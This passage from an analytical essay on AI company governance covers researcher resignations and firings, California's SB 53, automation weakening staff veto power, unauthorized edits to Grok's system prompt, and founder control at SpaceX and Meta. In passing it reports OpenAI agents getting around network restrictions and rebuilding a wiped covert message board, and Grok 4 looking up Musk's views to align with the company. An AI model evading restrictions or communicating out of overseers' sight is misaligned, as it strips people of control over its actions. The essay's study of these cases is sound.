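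Amodei and Altman made their commitments on evaluators only days later. Coxon may have added to the pressure or affected the timing, but Amodei had already signed the July letter, and an outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack had come out in late August. A plan to let outsiders work permanently inside a company also probably took more than a few days to prepare. No public evidence shows that Coxon's resignation, or any other in 2026, reversed a decision to train or release a model.

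This is what one would expect from the four conditions, since Anthropic could go on training models without Coxon and he left alone. A single resignation works mainly by drawing attention, which a person can sometimes do without resigning. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for flaws in its alignment methods, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%. He also said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He stayed in his job, where he can still see what the company is doing.

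Resigning can weaken opposition inside a company. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that the people who care most about an organization's quality are often the first to leave, which removes its most demanding critics. If the most worried researchers leave one at a time, those who remain will find it harder to organize a protest.

### What the law protects

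Employees who stay and speak up need protection against dismissal. In June 2024, shortly after the dispute over exit agreements, a group of current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees asked for such protection. They said broad confidentiality agreements still stopped them from raising concerns outside their companies, according to the South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*.

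California answered part of this request with SB 53, a frontier AI law that took effect in January 2026. It bars developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law itself. Developers also may not use contracts or policies to prevent such reports. An employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the authority to investigate or fix the problem. If she sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors every quarter, so directors get information that management hasn't selected.

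Employees' legal protections have large gaps. SB 53's new protections cover employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so a researcher who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify. An older California law protects other employees, but only when they report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of law, and a company can take serious risks without breaking the law. SB 53 doesn't protect a warning to a journalist or an independent testing organization, and it gives no one the right to stop a release. Federal labor law protects employees who act together over pay and working conditions, but it may not cover a walkout over whether to release a model. It also excludes supervisors, a category that may include many senior researchers.

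A dispute at OpenAI soon showed how much it matters whom employees talk to. Around the start of October 2026, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it suspected of leaking the internal designs of its models. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that OpenAI's security staff had asked them to unlock their personal phones and had found that some of them used disappearing messages with an outside safety researcher.

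Korbak says the only reason he was given for his firing was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the Hugging Face attack. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for that investigation. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post that The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduced. He believes he was really fired for spending months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's inbox. She says the IT department had failed to remove her access to the inbox, and that she reported it within minutes of opening the email. All three deny leaking.

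OpenAI says that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* notes that the company was no more specific in public. Outsiders can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss people who leak its most valuable secrets, but it could also use such a charge to get rid of critics.

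SB 53 would give the researchers' conversations with METR little protection, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of OpenAI. It might protect their warnings to their superiors, if a court found the danger they described specific enough. But a dismissal frightens colleagues long before a lawsuit is resolved. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, the three researchers wrote that their former colleagues no longer knew what they were allowed to say.

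OpenAI replied that it agreed with the letter's recommendations and still intended to bring in outside evaluators. Outside evaluators' access also has limits. Under Anthropic's agreement with METR, staff are to share information freely, except about model architectures, the designs that the OpenAI researchers were worried about. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that for now the laboratories alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

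### When the company no longer needs its staff

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove leaders' need for other people's cooperation. They are mostly concerned with small groups that seize control of a country, and Davidson discusses the danger at length in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). Applied to an AI company, the argument has four premises:

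1. Leaders need many people to carry out their decisions, and those people can refuse.
2. AI systems will become able to do those people's work.
3. Leaders will be able to make the systems obey them more reliably than people do.
4. Nobody else will be able to stop leaders from using the systems in this way.

If all four are true, a leader can go ahead with a decision that the whole staff opposes. The argument is easier to make for a company than for a country, because a chief executive doesn't need soldiers to release a model over her staff's objections. She only needs someone or something to train the model and switch it on.

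The events of November 2023 are good evidence for the first premise. The most relevant figures for the second come from Anthropic, which reported in September 2026 that its AI model, Claude, "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. By May, Claude was also writing more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software.

These figures show rapid change, but they don't measure how well Anthropic could manage without its staff. The company reported the figures itself and used its own models to rate the work. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Writing code is also a smaller part of research than it may seem, because someone has to choose the experiments and decide whether to believe the results. A company that has automated a quarter of its research may still come to a complete halt if the people who do the rest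 walk out.

The third premise looks doubtful at present. In the incidents of 2026, OpenAI's agents got around network restrictions and communicated with each other when they were supposed to be separate. OpenAI wiped their message board, but they built a new one within days of testing resuming. A leader who replaced her staff with agents like these could not fully control them. However, their disobedience does not replace the staff's veto, because the agents weren't refusing to take part in something harmful. If developers learn to make agents obedient, they will solve a safety problem but also make the staff easier to do without.

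Davidson and his co-authors propose building AI models that refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and having outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. A company could also train its agents to refuse to release a model that the safety team hasn't approved. That would restore a kind of veto, though it would be only as secure as the controls on who may retrain the agents or rewrite their instructions. The fourth premise depends on such controls, and on whether directors, evaluators or regulators would find out in time. Automation also makes it harder for them to find out, because fewer employees are there to notice a problem and report it.

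### The cost of a walkout

A hypothetical example shows how quickly employees could lose bargaining power. Suppose a company's research is worth $100 million a week, and replacing all its researchers would take 26 weeks. If its AI systems can do a share of the work, *a*, in the meantime, a walkout costs the company (1 − *a*) × $2.6 billion. The chief executive wants to release a model early, which she expects to bring in an extra $1 billion, and the researchers threaten to leave if she does.

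| Share of work that AI can carry on alone | Loss per week | Loss over 26 weeks | Would the threat stop a $1 billion decision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 million | $2.6 billion | Yes |
| 26% | $74 million | $1.92 billion | Yes |
| 60% | $40 million | $1.04 billion | Only just |
| 80% | $20 million | $520 million | No |
| 95% | $5 million | $130 million | No |

The researchers lose their veto over this decision when AI can carry on with more than about 62% of the work. They would lose it sooner over decisions worth less to the company. For a decision worth $2 billion, they would lose it once AI could carry on with a quarter of the work.

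Automation may also shorten the company's recovery time. If AI tools could explain the old team's code to newcomers and cut it from 26 weeks to 10, a walkout at 26% automation would cost $740 million instead of $1.92 billion. The chief executive could then go ahead, even though people still did about three quarters of the work.

The example assumes the automated work continues when people leave, which may be wrong. Suppose AI does 95% of the work, but 20 specialists have to check each training run before the next one can start. If they walk out, everything stops, and the company loses the full $100 million a week. Over 26 weeks the cost is back to $2.6 billion, and 20 people now have the power that the whole research staff had before. They could also agree on a plan much more easily than a thousand people could.

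This is a serious reply to the argument from automation, and it fits Rajan and Zingales's view that power comes from access to a critical resource. But the specialists might not keep that power for long. Management knows who they are and can pay them enormous sums, choose them for their loyalty, or train backups. If a replacement needs only two weeks to learn the job, the cost of a walkout falls to $200 million. A chief executive in a hurry could also drop the checks and start the next run without the specialists, unless the software or someone outside the company prevented it.

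The specialists may also have different interests from the staff they replaced. Among a thousand researchers, some will object to almost anything dangerous, and the group sees the work from many perspectives. Twenty highly paid people with large shareholdings might use their position to ask for more money or to get their own way about a model's behavior.

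## The unauthorized changes to Grok's instructions, 2025

Staff can exert power by walking out, but those with production access can also change a live product without asking anyone. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said unapproved edits of this kind altered its chatbot, Grok, twice in 2025. Grok has its own app and also replies to posts on X, the social network that became part of xAI in March 2025.

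### May 14

On May 14, 2025, Grok began answering unrelated questions with remarks about South African politics. Newsday (2025) reported that one user had asked about the streaming service Max going back to the name HBO. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show with the question "is this true?" and got a reply about "white genocide". The term refers to the claim that white South African farmers are victims of an organized campaign of killing. South Africa's government strongly denies the claim, but Musk, who was born there, has often repeated versions of it.

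Outsiders noticed the problem before xAI commented on it. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler documented it first, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and Gizmodo and CNBC then independently confirmed the pattern. xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, as Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted, and posted an explanation late on Thursday.

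VentureBeat reproduced that explanation in full. xAI said that at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone made "an unauthorized modification" to the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The new text "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic", which broke the company's policies. xAI already required a review of prompt changes, and it said the review "was circumvented in this incident" but did not explain how.

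xAI never published the offending text. Grok's own version of it, which *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* quotes with a warning that chatbots are unreliable about themselves, was an order to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real" and to bring it up even in answer to unrelated questions. But when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, Grok denied it, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. Golbeck's reasoning is better evidence. Chatbot answers normally vary, yet Grok's kept making nearly identical points, so she concluded that someone had written the response in. She also thought the person had made a mistake that caused it to appear far more often than intended. If she was right, a more competent edit would have affected only questions about South Africa, and users might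 not have noticed it for weeks.

The time of the reversal is also uncertain. xAI gave the start time to within a few minutes but gave no end time. Platformer wrote that the replies stopped within a few hours and that many were deleted. Newsday dated the fixes to Wednesday and reported that the replies had apparently stopped spreading by Thursday.

The replies are well established, since many people saw them and journalists reproduced them. A change of instructions very likely caused them. The public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorized, that somebody got around a review, and that xAI investigated thoroughly. Journalists generally reported that an employee was responsible. xAI implied this in its statement by promising that employees would no longer be able to edit the prompt without review, but it didn't say who had made the change or whether one person had acted alone.

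An unauthorized edit can become a convenient explanation. On May 15 Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jewish deaths in the Holocaust, and xAI blamed the previous day's edit. If staff had reversed that edit on May 14, it is hard to see how it affected an answer on May 15. The official prompt that xAI published on May 15 told Grok to be "extremely skeptical" and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media, which is at least as plausible a cause.

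### The February edit

xAI had been more forthcoming about a similar edit three months earlier. Grok 3, released in mid-February, repeatedly named Musk and Donald Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation. Users then found that its system prompt included the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder who led xAI's engineering, confirmed the edit. He said an employee had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone for confirmation (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). He added that the person had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that staff had undone the change as soon as people pointed it out, and that Musk "was not involved at any point".

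Accounts of how the edit got through conflict somewhat. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that reviewers had missed it before a larger update went live. If so, a review took place but did not catch the edit. That failure differs both from an employee consulting nobody and from the circumvention that xAI described in May.

Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI let users see Grok's prompt and they had caught the problem. He had a point, since in February users could read the actual instruction, while in May they could only infer it from strange replies. But xAI was open only about the prompt. By April, when asked who spread the most misinformation, Grok 2 and Grok 3 no longer named Musk and Trump and instead answered that the biggest spreader was hard to identify. xAI said the prompt had not changed. The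 Decoder suspected further training or another adjustment on xAI's servers, and when someone asked xAI to disclose those methods too, Babuschkin replied, "Good point." Whatever the cause, the new answers favored Musk, much as the employee in February had wanted, but this time users had no instruction in the prompt to find.

### How a company controls changes to a prompt

Software companies usually change a live product in stages. An employee proposes an edit in a shared system that records the old text, the new text and the author. A second person reviews the edit and approves or rejects it. Release software then checks for the approval, runs tests and copies the new version to the servers, perhaps for a small share of users at first. An access log records who did what and when, and the company keeps the previous version so that staff can restore it (a rollback). These stages match Fama and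 Jensen's division of a decision fairly closely, with the edit as initiation, the review as ratification, the release as implementation and the log as monitoring.

The second person's approval is a barrier only if the software enforces it, and even companies with strict software tend to leave gaps. Some store prompts as settings, separately from the code that reviewers check. Engineers often have emergency access so that one person can repair an outage at night. The people who run the review system may be able to approve their own work. A company can't easily abolish emergency access, because outages would last longer, but it can have the system alert several other people the moment someone uses it.

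None of these safeguards tests whether a change is wise. A reviewer who shares the author's opinions, or who fears the person behind the request, can still approve a bad edit and document the approval correctly.

### Who made the May change?

xAI has named nobody and has not said what happened to the person or people responsible. There are three main possibilities.

An employee may have acted alone, which is how most readers understood xAI's statement. There was a precedent in February. The motive is less clear. VentureBeat suggested a political stunt, a disgruntled employee making a point or an experiment that went wrong. An employee might also have wanted to please Musk, who was posting about South Africa that week because the Trump administration had just admitted a group of white South Africans as refugees.

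An employee may instead have acted on instructions, which is compatible with everything xAI said. If a manager told an engineer to skip the review and make a change quickly, that would not authorize the change under the company's rules, so xAI could truthfully call it an unauthorized modification that violated its policies.

The last possibility is that a senior person made the edit directly. Many people suspected Musk, because the replies echoed his opinions. Grok's reply to a *Rolling Stone* writer who raised this suspicion was that Musk "wouldn't need to sneak around like some intern". Grok had no special knowledge of the matter. Someone who can order a change does have little reason to bypass a review for secrecy, but he may well bypass it out of impatience. In February Babuschkin had explicitly denied that Musk was involved, but xAI's statement in May contained no such denial. The omission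 is only weak evidence of his involvement, since companies often leave things out of short statements.

Musk's opinions do little to show which of the three explanations is right, because an ambitious employee, an obedient one and Musk himself could all have written the same line. xAI has records that would help more.

| Evidence | An employee alone | An employee on instruction | A senior person directly |
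|---|---|---|---|
| Access log | An employee's account made the edit. | An employee's account made the edit. | A senior person's account made the edit, unless he borrowed another. |
| Earlier messages | No superior had asked for it. | A superior had asked for the change. | There may be none. |
| Aftermath | The company disciplined or dismissed the employee. | The company was lenient, or paid for silence. | Nobody was disciplined. |

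An investigator could probably tell from the log whether a senior person made the edit, but not whether an employee acted alone or followed orders, since both would leave the same entry. To establish that, the investigator would also need messages or sworn testimony, and a spoken instruction might leave no written record. Until someone sees this evidence, the simplest explanation is that an employee acted alone, but accepting it means trusting a company that had strong reasons to prefer it.

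### July: a change the company made itself

On July 4, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". Four days later, the bot on X was praising Hitler, calling itself "MechaHitler" and sometimes making antisemitic remarks unprompted. This time xAI blamed an update rather than an unauthorized edit. In the explanation quoted by Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), it said the update, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had unexpectedly restored a set of outdated instructions. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to reply "just like a human", which led it to repeat and reinforce the hatred in other people's posts.

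xAI said it had found these lines by experiment, removing pieces of the instructions to see which ones caused the trouble. The account is more detailed than the one in May, but some people doubted that a few sentences could explain so much. The programmer Ian Bicking, quoted by Willison, argued that a small change to the prompt could not push other companies' models into Nazism, so xAI's approach to safety must have been looser to begin with. Musk gave partly different explanations. On July 9 he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". Three days later, in a post quoted by Maginative (2025), he wrote that he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem with the system prompt but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level".

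xAI described the July fault as the unexpected result of an update to its own code, and it did more damage than the edit in May. The company did not say who had reviewed or approved the update. Somebody at xAI had also written the outdated instructions in the first place, presumably with approval. Change control would have helped only if a reviewer had noticed that the update revived them, or if tests had caught the result before release. Approval alone would not have been enough, since OpenAI's flattering update that April had been fully authorized.

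The post about the foundation model is also relevant to who was responsible for the May edit, because it shows that Musk worked on the prompt, either by writing text himself or by directing those who did. It doesn't establish that he did so in May, when he may have had no reason to.

### Does an owner's wish count as permission?

Musk was xAI's chief executive as well as its dominant owner, a position he now holds through SpaceX. His right to tell an engineer what to put in a prompt probably came from his role as chief executive, not from his shares. If he proposes an edit and a reviewer approves it, the edit is authorized, even if it is self-serving.

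An order to skip the review is a harder case. A chief executive can usually change an internal policy, and xAI's lawyers might argue that ordering an exception is equivalent to changing it. But then the policy protects the company against everyone except the person with the most power to misuse the product. The better view is that the chief executive may abolish the rule openly, but an edit that breaks it while it is in force is unauthorized, even if he asked for it. Abolishing the rule openly gives colleagues a chance to object, which they don't have if they never hear about an exception.

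An owner's wish carries less authority than an order. Suppose Musk complains on X that Grok trusts the wrong newspapers, and an engineer who reads this edits the prompt that night. Musk hasn't decided on the edit, seen its text, chosen its timing or accepted responsibility for it, and he can disown it if it goes badly. The engineer has the effective power and uses it to act on a guess about what Musk wants. The February edit may have been like this, since the employee apparently expected the company to welcome it. If such guesses counted as permission, the owner would benefit when they worked and employees would take the blame when they didn't.

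Grok 4, released on July 9, made the same kind of guess. When asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's statements before answering, apparently without being instructed to. According to xAI, the model reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was built by xAI, so it looked up the views of xAI or Musk "to align itself with the company". xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to come from independent analysis, not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

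An owner's preferences can also reach a model through official channels. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* reports that Business Insider saw internal documents in which xAI told the people who label its training data to mark examples of "woke ideology". Guidelines like these change a model more slowly than a prompt edit does, but they are authorized and much harder for users to detect.

By January 2026, X users had been getting Grok to make sexualized pictures of real people, some of whom appeared to be children. CNN, citing an unnamed source, reported that Musk had complained about restrictions on Grok's image tools before the scandal and that three members of xAI's safety staff had left at around the same time. xAI later restricted the tools. If the report is accurate, employees already knew that the head of the company wanted fewer restrictions, so nobody had to bypass a review. It is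 not publicly known whether Musk ordered any particular safeguard removed or why the three people left.

### Did xAI keep its promises?

After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could review "every prompt change". It also promised further checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock.

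xAI published its prompts at once, but the record was incomplete within two months. The instructions that it blamed for the antisemitic posts did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts, Willison found. Two days before xAI's explanation, he had picked out a different line, about not shying away from politically incorrect claims, as the likely cause. He had been studying the published text, which was the wrong text. He recommended that the software publish each prompt automatically when xAI put it into use, since staff were evidently copying the files by hand.

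xAI continued to publish its system prompts for a while, and was more open about them than most of its competitors. In July, outsiders could read the exact lines that xAI added to stop Grok 4 from consulting Musk's opinions. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI was still regularly releasing the full prompts for several products in November 2025, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems.

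xAI then seems to have stopped publishing its prompts. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's published prompts, listed the last update as six months earlier. In April, Willison had described Anthropic as the only major AI laboratory that published the system prompts of its chat products. He did not mention xAI, so he may have overlooked it or judged that its collection no longer counted. xAI may have had no new prompts to publish during those months, but this is unlikely because it changes Grok so often.

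xAI has not described the new checks or let an outsider test them, so it is harder to tell whether it added the extra review. The July episode is weak evidence on whether an employee could still edit the prompt alone, because xAI traced the fault to a code update that it did not call unauthorized. In the safety framework it published in December, xAI (2025) promised to make particular people responsible for particular risks and to carry out periodic audits. It also listed system prompts among its safeguards, because it uses them to instruct Grok to refuse dangerous requests. An unreviewed edit could therefore remove a protection as well as insert an opinion. But in the framework xAI did not name anyone who must approve a change to a prompt, and it did not promise to keep publishing the prompts.

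If the monitoring team existed by July, it did badly in its first public test. The faulty update went live at 11 p.m. on July 7 and ran for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. xAI said it noticed the bad replies "on the morning of July 8", so it left the bot running for at least three more hours. Investigating the cause may have taken that long, but staff could have switched off the replies first. In the December framework, xAI said it monitored Grok's public conversations on X and responded rapidly to risks, but it gave no figures for how quickly it noticed or fixed problems.

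A year later, in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a panel of academics and advocates gave xAI a failing grade and found no evidence of "a meaningful safety team". It also found no procedure linking the risk limits in xAI's framework to its decisions about releases. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. Its panel also judged mostly from public documents, so it might have missed a team that xAI had not disclosed. But xAI had promised the monitoring team in order to regain the public's trust, so it had little reason to hide one that worked.

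### Teaching a model whose instructions are legitimate

xAI trains Grok to obey an "instruction hierarchy", in which the developer's instructions outrank a user's. This makes it harder for users to talk the model out of its rules. It also makes the model more obedient to anyone who gets into the system prompt, including someone who had no right to edit it.

Anthropic has tried to train its model Claude to distinguish between the company and the individuals who work there. Its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the model should think and behave, and gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say on safety. Claude is supposed to withdraw its help and become passive if someone at the company tries to train it without authorization, or if the official processes themselves involve extreme misconduct. Even then it should not lie, sabotage anything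 or resist being shut down, because a model that fought back whenever it suspected wrongdoing would be dangerous whenever it was mistaken.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for its models' behavior, relies more on where an instruction appears. The document is the only source of its most basic rules, which users, outside developers and OpenAI's own system messages can't override. An employee who secretly edited a system prompt would gain power over the model's ordinary behavior but not over those rules. An advantage of this approach is that it doesn't require the model to identify who made the edit, which it usually can't do.

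A model receives the text of its prompt but not the access log, so Grok may have had no way to tell whether a reviewer had approved the line added on May 14. At best, it could have treated an order to insert a political claim into unrelated conversations as suspicious. That would catch a crude edit, but a discreet one about a single subject would look like any other instruction. Engineers could give the model or the software around it proof of approval to check. For example, the release system could digitally sign each prompt that two people had approved, and the servers could reject unsigned prompts.

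Developers train rules like Anthropic's and OpenAI's into a model, so whoever can retrain the model can remove them, and whoever controls the official process can rewrite them. The rules protect much better against a junior employee acting alone than against a chief executive. If one person can approve the prompt, the training and the rules, that person's decisions are the official ones, and a model trained to follow official decisions will carry them out unless they involve extreme misconduct.

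## Founders who cannot be removed: Musk at SpaceX and Zuckerberg at Meta

Elon Musk can approve Grok's prompt, its training and the rules for changing both. Grok's developer, xAI, now belongs to SpaceX, his rocket and satellite company, whose share structure means that nobody there, including the directors, can dismiss him for making these decisions badly. OpenAI's directors, by contrast, were able to dismiss Sam Altman, though not to keep him out. Mark Zuckerberg's hold on Meta is similar to Musk's on SpaceX but slightly weaker.

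### How SpaceX came to own xAI

SpaceX acquired xAI on February 2, 2026, paying entirely in its own shares. The deal valued xAI at about $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Musk controlled both companies, so he was on both sides of the sale. SpaceX went public in June at $135 a share.

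The acquisition also gave Musk some power over a rival developer. According to SpaceX's prospectus, *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (June 3, 2026), Anthropic agreed in May to rent about 325,000 chips in xAI's data centers for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. After the first three months, either side can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Musk could then take the chips away from Anthropic, but SpaceX would lose $15 billion a year in rent, compared with its total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025.

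### What the prospectus gives Musk

SpaceX has two classes of voting shares. The public bought Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Musk and a few other insiders hold Class B shares, which carry ten. The Class B holders alone elect 51% of the directors, rounded up, which would be five on a board of nine. All shareholders vote together on the remaining seats, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

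Only a majority of SpaceX's Class B votes can remove Musk from the board or from his posts as chief executive and chairman. He holds 91.6% of that class, so nobody can remove him without his consent. This goes further than ordinary founder control. Boards usually decide whether to remove a chief executive, and controlling shareholders rely on their power to replace the board, the Harvard law professor Lucian Bebchuk told Reuters in a report carried by Deccan Chronicle (*Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*). Under the usual arrangement, directors could dismiss a founder by surprise and explain their decision before he replaced them, but at SpaceX such a vote would have no effect.

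SpaceX is also a controlled company, meaning that one holder or group controls the election of its directors. Nasdaq therefore does not require it to have a majority of independent directors or independent committees for pay and nominations. It still needs a fully independent audit committee, which will review most deals between the company and its insiders.

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Texas law presumes that the directors and officers of a listed company acted in good faith and on an informed basis. A shareholder who sues must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of law or an act beyond the company's powers. SpaceX's bylaws also allow only shareholders who together hold at least 3% of the shares, worth about $53 billion at the offering price, to sue on the company's behalf.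 *‘It’s crazy’: SpaceX could set records as the least shareholder-friendly public company* (Tully, 2026) suggested that only Musk was likely to own enough, but the prospectus shows at least one other holder above 3%. Funds run by Antonio Gracias own nearly 4%. Gracias is a SpaceX director, and his firm leases computing equipment to xAI, so he is unlikely to sue.

Tully also reported that shareholders would have to take all their claims to arbitration. The June version of the prospectus is a little less strict: disputes go to Texas's Business Court, and arbitration is only for cases that another court refuses to transfer there. Shareholders still give up jury trials and, unless the company consents, class actions.

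SpaceX put Musk's share of the votes at 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks that sold the shares used their option to buy more. The final prospectus of June 12 gives the same figures, according to orthogonal.info's *The SpaceX 424B Prospectus Is Free on SEC EDGAR* (2026). A higher figure, 84.4%, includes shares that Musk could still acquire through stock options. Based on the share counts, he owns about 46% of the company, or about 40% excluding restricted shares he has not yet earned. Many reports give him 79% of the votes and 42% of the equity, but those figures predate the public filing.

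### How little stock a founder needs

Suppose a founder holds all of a company's Class B stock, which carries ten votes per share, and every other share carries one vote. If her Class B shares make up a fraction *f* of all the shares, she has a majority of the votes when 10*f* > 1 − *f*, so *f* must be greater than 1/11, or about 9.1%. A founder who starts with half the company could sell four fifths of her stake and still hold a majority of the votes.

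Musk needs about 12.1% of the company's shares for a majority of all votes, because other people hold some of the Class B shares. He can keep his job and choose most of the directors with less, since both depend only on a majority of Class B. A Class B share normally converts to Class A when it is sold, so the class shrinks as Musk sells. If the other Class B holders keep their roughly 477 million shares, Musk needs only slightly more than that number, or 3.6% of the company, for a majority of the class.

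| What Musk keeps | Share of the company | Share of all votes | Share of Class B votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything he held at the offering | 46.4% | 82.4% | 91.6% |
| Just enough for half of all votes | 12.1% | 50% | 76.8% |
| Only his unearned restricted shares | 10.0% | 44.8% | 73.2% |
| Just enough for half of Class B | 3.6% | 22.0% | 50% |

These figures use the share counts in the June prospectus, before the banks' option to buy more shares, and assume that Musk sells all his Class A stock first. He can already vote his restricted shares, even though they have not vested. A billion of them vest only if SpaceX reaches a series of market values and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Another 302 million depend on market values and on data centers away from Earth. Musk could sell every share he owns outright and still choose most of the board by voting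 his restricted shares.

### The objections

Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX's Governance*, address investors who think nobody could run SpaceX better. Such investors might want Musk free to set strategy, but they have no reason to assume he will share the proceeds fairly. Bebchuk and Kastiel argue that he could award himself enormous pay, buy the company's assets cheaply or take business opportunities SpaceX might have pursued. They slightly overstate the last point, because the charter makes an exception for opportunities offered to him expressly and solely as a director or officer of SpaceX. The audit committee could also object to a sale of assets, although Musk has the votes to elect its members.

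They also doubt that the best leader today will still be the best in thirty years. Musk was 54 when they wrote. If he dies or loses his faculties, control will presumably pass to his heirs or the managers of his trusts, whom the prospectus does not name. Someone unknown to the public could therefore inherit the final say over what an AI developer trains and releases.

Their objection about incentives follows from the arithmetic above, because Musk can sell most of his shares and keep control, and he would then bear little of the loss from his own bad decisions. Finally, Musk has not committed to giving SpaceX any set amount of time, although the company has committed to keeping him. Bebchuk and Kastiel point out that he spent long periods away from Tesla while buying Twitter and, later, while leading DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project. An absent chief executive who can't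 be dismissed leaves his staff to guess what he wants, as an employee apparently did with Grok's prompt in February 2025.

The managers of three groups of public pension funds, which together held more than $1 trillion, had already written to SpaceX on May 13. In *Letter to SpaceX re*, Levine, DiNapoli and Frost (2026) called the reported plans the most management-favorable structure ever brought to American public markets at that scale. They asked for one vote per share, or else for the extra votes to expire within seven years, and for SpaceX to drop the removal clause, the arbitration rule and the 3% threshold. They also wanted a board with an independent majority and a separate chairman, and a requirement that outside shareholders approve any large deal with Musk's other companies.

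A week after the letter, SpaceX published its prospectus with every provision that the funds had criticized, Tully reported. On June 9 the Council of Institutional Investors, an association of large shareholders, complained again, warning that buyers of Class A shares would have "little or no voice" in the company's governance (CII 2026). Investors still bought about $75 billion of stock within days. The funds' threat was weak because they could hardly avoid buying the stock themselves. They invest much of their money in index funds, which must buy whatever joins the index.

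### A mission or a manager?

Supporters of founder control argue that it lets a company pursue projects that take longer than most shareholders will wait. SpaceX's AI business lost $6.4 billion from operations in 2025, and the company expects to invest for years before the business makes steady profits. A chief executive who could be fired over a bad year might have cut the spending. The same protection could also let a founder delay a dangerous model while competitors release theirs and investors complain.

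Investors accepted these terms voluntarily. SpaceX clearly warned them that the share structure would limit or preclude their ability to influence the company. Investors who fear that a founder will abuse his position can pay less for the shares, so the founder and the other existing owners bear part of the cost. Some buyers may be willing to pay more because Musk has this freedom.

This is a good argument about investors who choose their own shares. It is weaker for people whose pensions are in index funds, and it doesn't apply to people who own no shares but may be harmed by what an AI model does, because they never had a price to accept or refuse.

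The argument from long horizons also assumes that the protected person will keep pursuing the long-term goal. SpaceX describes its mission as spreading life to other planets, learning how the universe works and carrying consciousness beyond Earth. The removal clause protects Musk by name, so it protects that mission only for as long as he believes in it. Most of his restricted shares depend on a colony on Mars, but that condition affects his money and not his votes. If he lost interest in Mars, he would have the same control over the company. Class F, the special voting share of Anthropic's founders, raises the same question of whether the founders will keep pursuing the company's mission.

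### Zuckerberg and the Muse delay

Facebook, as Meta was then called, gave ten-vote shares to several early holders, including Zuckerberg, before it listed in 2012. As the others sold, their extra votes disappeared and Zuckerberg's share of the votes grew. In recent years he has held about 61% of the votes with 13–14% of the shares, not far above the 9.1% minimum needed for a majority with ten-vote shares.

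Meta has no equivalent of SpaceX's removal clause, so its directors could lawfully dismiss Zuckerberg as chief executive. Levine and colleagues considered SpaceX's structure more restrictive for this reason. But the difference would matter only until Zuckerberg replaced the board, because he could use his votes to elect new directors and have them reappoint him.

Zuckerberg's role in Meta's AI strategy is unusually visible. In July 2024 he published a signed letter explaining why Meta would let anyone download the weights of its Llama models. Once a model's weights were public, even he could not withdraw it. Shareholders who thought the policy reckless or wasteful could not have outvoted him.

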